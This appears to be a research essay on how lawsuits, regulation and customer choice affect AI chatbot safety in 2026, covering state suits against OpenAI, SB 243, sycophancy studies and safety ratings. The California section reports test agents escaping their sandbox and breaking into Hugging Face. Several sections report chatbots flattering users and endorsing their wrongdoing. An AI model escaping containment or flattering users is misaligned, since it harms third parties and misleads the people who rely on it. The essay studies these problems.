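| ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing | OpenAI tested GPT-4o for one week in 2024 instead of several months | Which public statement promised more |

The claim about teenagers looks like Florida's best target, because it is fairly specific and parents may rely on it. But "helps keep teens safe" is a weaker promise than "keeps teens safe." Some of the main evidence also predates the parental controls OpenAI added in September 2025. Adam Raine died that April, and the researchers who posed as teenagers published their results in August. Florida presents the claim as current in June 2026, so it needs evidence about ChatGPT at that time. It cites a journalist's test from May 2026 in which ChatGPT recommended a rifle during a simulated plan for a mass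 shooting, but does not say whether the journalist posed as a teenager.

The allegation about testing most directly connects commercial pressure to a safety decision. Florida alleges that OpenAI moved up GPT-4o's launch to the day before a Google release, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. One employee said the company had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch." Internal records could confirm or refute the allegation. But the complaint quotes no ad telling users how long OpenAI tests its models. Without such a statement, Florida would have to argue that OpenAI's silence was misleading, or rely on an unfairness claim.

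Other evidence is weaker. Florida cites the MIT finding that the heaviest ChatGPT users were lonelier, but does not mention that the finding is only a correlation.

Florida wants the court to stop the alleged practices, require parental consent before OpenAI collects data from children under 13, and impose penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. It also seeks damages for negligence and defective design. OpenAI has denied responsibility for a shooting at Florida State University that features prominently in the complaint. Florida is separately investigating whether the company is criminally liable for that shooting, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

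Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, may not give OpenAI much of a defense. Courts have refused to apply it to chatbots, according to Stan (2026) in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*.

### California's suit over runaway agents

California's suit of November 16 concerns a safety failure that harmed another company rather than a ChatGPT user. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

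Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive. His most specific allegation is that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. These figures are much easier to check than a mission statement, but the gap between them does not necessarily show deception, because OpenAI may have used a narrower definition of an incident in its public list or described the list as incomplete.

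Bonta may also find it hard to show that the missing incidents were material to consumers, because someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes might not care about them. California therefore also brings a public nuisance claim against OpenAI, which concerns harm to the community and does not depend on anyone's decision to use a product.

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singles out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has published detailed technical and independent reports. This response is relevant to whether OpenAI was unusually careless, but other labs' problems do not excuse a company for misdescribing its own.

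California is seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. The combined penalty would be about $265,000 if each of the 53 or more undisclosed incidents were one violation, but $50 billion if the court counted 10 million misled users (an invented figure).

| | Florida | The eight states | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed in 2026 | June 1 | October 14 | November 16 |
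| Main concern | Harm to users, especially children | Harm to users, especially children, and runaway agents | Runaway agents |
| Main legal claims | Deception, unfairness, negligence, defective design, public nuisance | Violations of consumer protection law | Unfair competition, public nuisance |
| Stage | Awaiting a decision | Early, with no findings | Just filed |

### Does a target for daily users contradict the promise about time spent?

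In its January 2026 advertising principles, OpenAI said it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. Three months earlier, the Code Orange memo had set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of 2025. Florida's complaint does not cite the statement, but a court might test a safety claim like this one against internal documents such as the memo.

Total time is the number of daily users multiplied by the average minutes each of them spends. Suppose OpenAI compared its current product with two new versions (all figures invented):

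| Version | Daily users | Minutes per user | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 100 | 12 | 1,200 |
| A | 105 | 10 | 1,050 |
| B | 100 | 15 | 1,500 |

Version A meets the 5% goal even though total time falls by an eighth. A company optimizing for time would choose Version B. The goal is therefore consistent with what OpenAI literally said.

The dates also help OpenAI, because its statement is in the present tense and was published 16 days after the goal ran out. A state would need to show that OpenAI had renewed the goal, or find an earlier statement to compare with the goal. One such statement is from August 2025, when OpenAI wrote that it cared more about whether people got what they came for than about time spent or clicks. But in the same post OpenAI said it also looked at whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, so it had not hidden its interest in return visits.

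"Optimize" is also narrower than "measure." OpenAI could record minutes of use to plan how many processors it needs without breaking its promise. It would have a serious problem if training rewards, launch decisions or staff bonuses depended on those minutes. A target for messages per user would be harder to judge, since more messages usually take more time.

A state's best argument would be that the promise creates a misleading overall impression. A parent might reasonably understand it to mean that OpenAI does not try to make people use ChatGPT more, and a target for daily users conflicts with that. On the public evidence, this is probably not enough to show deception. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users* describes the states' June subpoena for documents on engagement and retention, which would contain more useful evidence.

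### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC asked about engagement before the states did. In September 2025, it sent orders about companion chatbots to seven companies (Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI), but not to Luka. The FTC asked how the companies make money from engagement, test for harm, approve characters and enforce age limits, and what they tell users and parents about the risks.

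These questions cover both the companies' safety claims and their business. The answers might reveal, for example, whether a company had found that its most distressed users were also its most profitable. But the FTC asked the questions under its power to study an industry, which does not require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law or to take action afterward.

More than a year later, the FTC appears to have published no findings and brought no case from the inquiry. Such studies are slow; the FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and did not publish its report until September 2024. The states have moved faster. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* described Kentucky's January suit against Character.AI as a template that other states could adapt to their own laws.

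### What SB 243 requires

California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, sets rules for companion chatbots that apply whatever a company promises. Under the law, an operator must:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise
- maintain and publish a procedure for preventing suicide and self-harm content and for referring users in crisis to help
- remind users it knows are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
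- take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct
- report the number of its crisis referrals to the state each year, starting in July 2027.

People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York's narrower law, in force since November 2025, requires a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and regular reminders to users of all ages that they are not talking to a person.

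Before these laws existed, Character.AI offered crisis links and a notice after an hour of use, but it could have removed them at any time. The new duties apply regardless of what a company says in its ads.

SB 243 does much less about commercial incentives. An earlier draft would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage more use, but lawmakers removed that requirement. The law therefore does not ban manipulative replies to a user's goodbye. Its duties to minors also depend on the company knowing a user's age, which gives companies a reason not to check ages carefully.

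### Whether liability makes chatbots safer or promises vaguer

A company with an unsupported safety claim can fix the product so the claim is true, drop the claim, or keep the claim and risk a lawsuit. Suppose the fix costs $50 million, dropping the claim loses $10 million in sales, and keeping it carries a 20% chance of a $500 million penalty, for an expected cost of $100 million (all figures invented). The company will drop the claim, which makes its ads more accurate but doesn't make the chatbot safer.

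The result changes if the company is also liable for harm regardless of what it says. If unfairness and product liability suits would cost it an expected $60 million until it fixes the product, dropping the safety claim costs $70 million in total, which is more than the fix. The states' unfairness and defective design claims may therefore do more for users than their deception claims. The company would also choose the fix if dropping the safety claim lost it more than $50 million in sales.

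Two earlier cases are consistent with this. Slingshot stopped describing its app Ash as therapy but didn't change the app. Character.AI faced lawsuits over its design as well as its marketing, and ended open-ended chat for minors.

On October 30, 2026, two weeks after the eight states sued, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and give teenagers less practical information about weapons. It also promised a safety report every six months (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). There is no evidence that the suits caused the announcement. The limits on ChatGPT are fairly specific, but the promise to share "meaningful findings" lets OpenAI decide what to publish, so it would be hard to sue the company for breaking it.

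California's suit could also discourage disclosure. If OpenAI had not published a count of incidents, Bonta could not have contrasted 27 with 80. Companies may decide it is safer to publish nothing unless the law requires them to report such incidents, as SB 243 will require for crisis referrals.

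## Do users and buyers reward safer chatbots?

Even where the law does little, customers could push companies toward safer chatbots by choosing them. People often say they would. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. But their preferences when they use it are somewhat different.

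### What people prefer in experiments

The best-known experiments are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026). The researchers first compared 11 language models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts by people who other Reddit users said had behaved badly. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

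They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to an approving chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

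Participants nevertheless preferred the approving replies. They rated them 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted the chatbot 6% to 9% more. In the live chat, they also rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher.

These results depend partly on the comparison chatbot, which was quite harsh. According to the 2025 preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the researchers told it to treat users' actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable." Most people would prefer a gentler adviser, even if they didn't want flattery. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, explaining that people often took neutral replies as approval.

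In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, well above the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one tended to praise its objectivity. In a separate three-week study with 1,364 people, the sycophantic chatbot's users felt increasingly understood, so its appeal didn't wear off quickly.

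In another experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more than a conversation with a neutral chatbot did. Some of the difference that Cheng and colleagues measured may therefore have arisen because disapproval made people more apologetic.

Two other studies suggest that demand for flattery has limits. Naveed and Fain used instructions to create four versions of one model, including an "objective" version, the ordinary version, and two increasingly sycophantic ones. In one study, about 200 people discussed policy questions with one of these versions. In the other, about 200 different people used one to improve their emails. The objective version was much more accurate when a user pushed back, scoring 81.9% on one test, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the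 most sycophantic. Yet people found it less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. The sycophantic versions had no clear advantage over the ordinary one, but with only about 50 people per version in each study, a modest advantage could easily have gone undetected.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) had more statistical power. The researchers gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. For each decision, people got no chatbot, an ordinary one or an especially sycophantic one. Participants found the especially sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. The researchers also put the same opening messages to 102 other models. All were sycophantic on average, but they had not become significantly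 more so since 2024.

The ordinary chatbot also did less harm than most experts expected. It gave people more arguments for the option they already favored, but those who initially leaned in opposite directions had closer views after using it. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82.3% had predicted that their views would move further apart.

All four studies make sense if people's approval rises with agreeableness up to about the level of today's chatbots and then levels off. A company should then expect lower ratings if it makes its model noticeably more candid than its rivals, as OpenAI found when users complained about GPT-5, and little gain if it makes the model much more flattering. HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, is a partial exception because it brought users back more often. Its increase in flattery may have been smaller than that of the especially sycophantic chatbot, which was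 more sycophantic than any of the 102 models. People may also want more affirmation about their personal lives than about their investments.

Some users also prefer candor. In the three-way choice, 227 of the 500 people picked the neutral or the challenging chatbot. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found a similar split among people who had noticed ChatGPT's flattery. Some complained that it agreed with every correction, even wrong ones, while others found its support therapeutic.

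### Claude's two surges in early 2026

Anthropic gained users twice in early 2026, after its ad-free campaign and during its dispute with the Defense Department. Both events gave people a chance to reward a company for its principles, though neither was about how Claude treats a user in trouble.

*Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off* (Ariel, 2026), a post for the app research firm Appfigures, reports that people downloaded Claude's app about 63,000 times a day in mid-January. Daily downloads reached 116,000 when Anthropic began teasing its commercials in early February, and about 225,000 after the Super Bowl on February 8. They then stayed at or above 200,000 through February 20, which Appfigures thought might be a new baseline. Twelve days is too short to show whether the new users kept using the app.

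Claude's user numbers rose much less than its downloads. EMARKETER's *Super Bowl ad boosts Anthropic's Claude 11%* cites data from the bank BNP Paribas showing an 11% rise in daily users, compared with 2.7% for ChatGPT, which also advertised during the game. ChatGPT may still have gained more users. It had about 250 million daily users on phones that spring, according to ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI's defense partnership sparks backlash*, and 2.7% of that is nearly 7 million. Claude would have needed more than 60 million daily users to gain as many at 11% growth.

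The second surge began on Friday, February 27, when OpenAI announced its agreement with the Defense Department after Anthropic refused the department's terms. US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% the next day, as Lee (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose 775%, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and Claude became the most popular iPhone app.

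A percentage increase in uninstalls does not show how many people left. If one user in 2,000 normally deletes the app each day (an invented figure), and that rate quadrupled, one in 500 would delete it. ChatGPT's downloads changed less sharply. Tech Digest reported that they fell 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, after a 14% rise just before the announcement. They ended the weekend only about 6% below their level before that rise (1.14 × 0.87 × 0.95 ≈ 0.94). Claude's downloads roughly doubled in two days, with increases of 37% and 51%.

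Fortune (2026) reported in early March that Claude's free active users had grown by more than 60% since the start of the year and that daily sign-ups had quadrupled. These figures are better evidence of lasting growth than a weekend of downloads, but they combine the effects of the campaign, the dispute and any product improvements. ChatGPT also kept growing and passed a billion weekly users that summer. The protest probably helped Claude considerably and did little lasting damage to ChatGPT.

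The direct financial reward was small. At its February peak, Claude's app brought Anthropic about $545,000 a day, or roughly $16 million a month, twice as much as before. Anthropic's total revenue averaged $2.7 billion a month in the first half of 2026. The app figure excludes website subscriptions, but even several times that amount would be a small part of total revenue.

### What people say about ads and what they do

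In its campaign, Anthropic assumed that many people would dislike ads enough to switch. Forrester, a research firm, polled 409 users of AI chatbots and search tools in the United States, Britain and Canada on the weekend of the Super Bowl. In its report, *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, 83% said they would keep using free versions despite ads, and 6% were expected to switch to a paid plan. Forrester drew the sample from its own online community and did not weight it to match the population.

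People often threaten to leave a service and then stay, so the share who left over ads may well be smaller than the poll implies. ChatGPT's growth during 2026 rules out a mass departure but could hide a smaller one, because new users replace those who leave. OpenAI could measure this fairly easily by comparing retention in similar groups of users with and without ads, but it has not published such a comparison.

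Respondents also disliked ads that are hard to tell apart from information, and the use of their data without permission. So those who stay may still reject some kinds of ads. Many may be staying because they believe OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence answers.

### What business customers pay for

Businesses are in a better position than consumers to reward some kinds of safety, because unreliable software costs them money. Suppose an insurer has AI agents process a million claims a year, and one in 10,000 goes badly wrong at a cost of $5,000 (all figures invented). The insurer loses $500,000 a year, so it should be willing to pay up to $250,000 more a year for a model that halves the error rate. It can also test both models on old claims before choosing.

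Claude's success with businesses suggests that they pay for this kind of reliability and for coding ability, but it is weak evidence that they pay for safety more broadly. In *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026), Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno suggest that a stronger commitment to users' welfare may attract safety-conscious businesses, but offer no sales data.

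Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause development was a rough test of whether customers chose Claude because of that commitment. If many had, some should have left, but Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier. Customers may have disliked the decision but stayed because Claude was good at their work, or they may never have heard about it. Either way, they gave Anthropic little financial reason to keep the commitment.

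### Comparing what companies say with what they document

Buyers can reward safety only if they can recognize it. Aaronson and Moreno tested how easily they can by comparing three kinds of evidence from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, a Chinese company. They searched the companies' websites for policies on matters such as self-harm and personal data. They read the technical documents that describe how the companies built and tested their models. They also asked an older and a newer model from each company the same five questions, including one about what the model does when a user is in severe distress.

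The three kinds of evidence often conflicted. xAI's website had no policy on self-harm, yet its Grok 4 model described a detailed crisis procedure that it supposedly follows "every single time." According to GPT-4o, OpenAI trains on conversations only if users opt in, but according to GPT-5, it does so unless they opt out. The technical documents explained little about how the companies protect individual users, and none of the four websites named a person responsible for protecting them.

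Aaronson and Moreno concluded that Google and OpenAI do more for users' rights and welfare than the other two companies, but they could not tell whether those efforts work. Asking a chatbot about its own safeguards cannot show this, because chatbots are not reliable sources on their makers' practices and can describe plausible procedures that do not exist. Simulating a crisis would be a better test. An ordinary buyer comparing these companies would have much the same information as Aaronson and Moreno, who studied it closely and found it inconsistent.

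### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is meant to save others the work of assessing AI companies' safety themselves. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, from public documents, test results and a company survey. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, covering 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

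Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 out of 4), followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The Future of Life Institute's summary gives the grades by area, shown here for five of the companies.

| Area | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
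|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D− |
| Current harms | 9 | B− | C | C | D− | F |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B− | C+ | C | C− | D |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | C | C− | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | B− | B− | D+ | D |

For someone choosing a chatbot, "current harms" is the most relevant row. Anthropic leads OpenAI and Google there by most of a letter grade, which gives some support to its reputation. Anthropic and OpenAI are tied in existential safety, which concerns catastrophes such as losing control of advanced AI. The experts decided for themselves how much each area counts. Their choices affect the size of the gaps between these five companies more than their order, because each company's letter grades match or beat those of the company ranked below it in every area. The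 institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much they disagreed.

Another weakness of the index for this purpose is that more than a quarter of its indicators measure how much a company discloses. Disclosure is valuable, but a company can improve those scores by publishing more without changing its chatbot. As eWeek noted, the scores do not certify how safely a model behaves in use.

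The experts found that reassuring public messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. They also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with that finding. Anthropic's C+ was better than its rivals' grades, but it does not mean the experts considered the company safe.

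### Safetywashing

Test scores can mislead in a different way from expert grades, even though they seem more objective. *Safetywashing* (2024) analyzed dozens of models' scores on many safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Scores on many of these benchmarks correlated strongly with the models' general ability and with the computing power used to train them. A company could therefore cite a more capable model's higher safety scores to present ordinary progress as safety work, a practice the paper called "safetywashing."

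For example, a benchmark might test models on common medical myths. A model with more medical knowledge will score higher even if its maker has done no safety work. If the correlation between general ability and benchmark scores were 0.9 (an invented figure), ability would account for 81% of the variation in scores (0.9² = 0.81), leaving only 19% for everything else.

Such a benchmark can still help a buyer, because a model that gives fewer dangerous answers is safer whatever the reason. Its main weakness is that it is a poor guide to how much effort a company puts into safety, and to risks that do not shrink as models improve. A fairer comparison would use models of similar ability.

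Two of the sycophancy studies suggest that better measures are possible. Naveed and Fain used a single underlying model, so the large differences in accuracy under pressure came from its instructions rather than from greater capability. In Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison, sycophancy showed no significant trend after 2024, even though models became far more capable, so a company could not improve its score on that measure just by building a bigger model.

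Testing has also expanded. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found more safety benchmarks than before, but concluded that responsible AI work is not keeping pace with deployment. In December, an independent tracker reported large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst (Whitehead, 2026, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*). These results could help businesses that use agents, but they reveal little about how a chatbot treats a distressed teenager.

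### What independent tests could change

When buyers cannot tell whether a chatbot is safer, a company has more reason to advertise safety than to provide it. Suppose a company has 10 million subscribers who each pay $240 a year (all figures are invented). Making its chatbot more candid would drive away 1% of them and cost the company $24 million. A $10 million advertising campaign about honesty would attract another 1%, whether or not the chatbot had changed. The company would gain $14 million from the campaign alone, but lose $10 million if it also made the chatbot more candid.

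Now suppose a trusted tester publishes how often each chatbot agrees with users who are wrong, and the most candid one gains 2% more subscribers as a result. That gain is worth $48 million, so making the change becomes the better choice. Most users could ignore the test, as long as it attracted slightly more people than the change drove away.

Claude's surges in early 2026 suggest that users can reward safer chatbots, because a minority did respond to principles they could easily understand. Users can see an ad or read about a refused contract in the news, but sycophancy is much harder to notice. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair," so a tester would have to show users the problem.

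Cheng and colleagues propose audits before release that measure how often a model endorses users' actions. Aaronson and Moreno want annual independent evaluations and a ban on government purchases from companies with poor records. The ban could be especially effective, because a government can read technical reports on behalf of millions of people who won't read them. Annual tests would be too slow by themselves, since HH disappeared within days of reaching the public. Testers would need to examine each major update and count unhelpful refusals as well as harmful answers, so that a company could not score well by making its chatbot refuse everything.

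A general seal of approval could do some harm. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery had a stronger effect on people who considered its source objective. The researchers measured that belief instead of assigning it at random, so the belief may not have caused the stronger effect. If it did, a badge certifying a chatbot as trustworthy could make its remaining flattery more persuasive. A specific result, such as "sides with users in 30% of disputes where they are at fault," would carry less of this risk.
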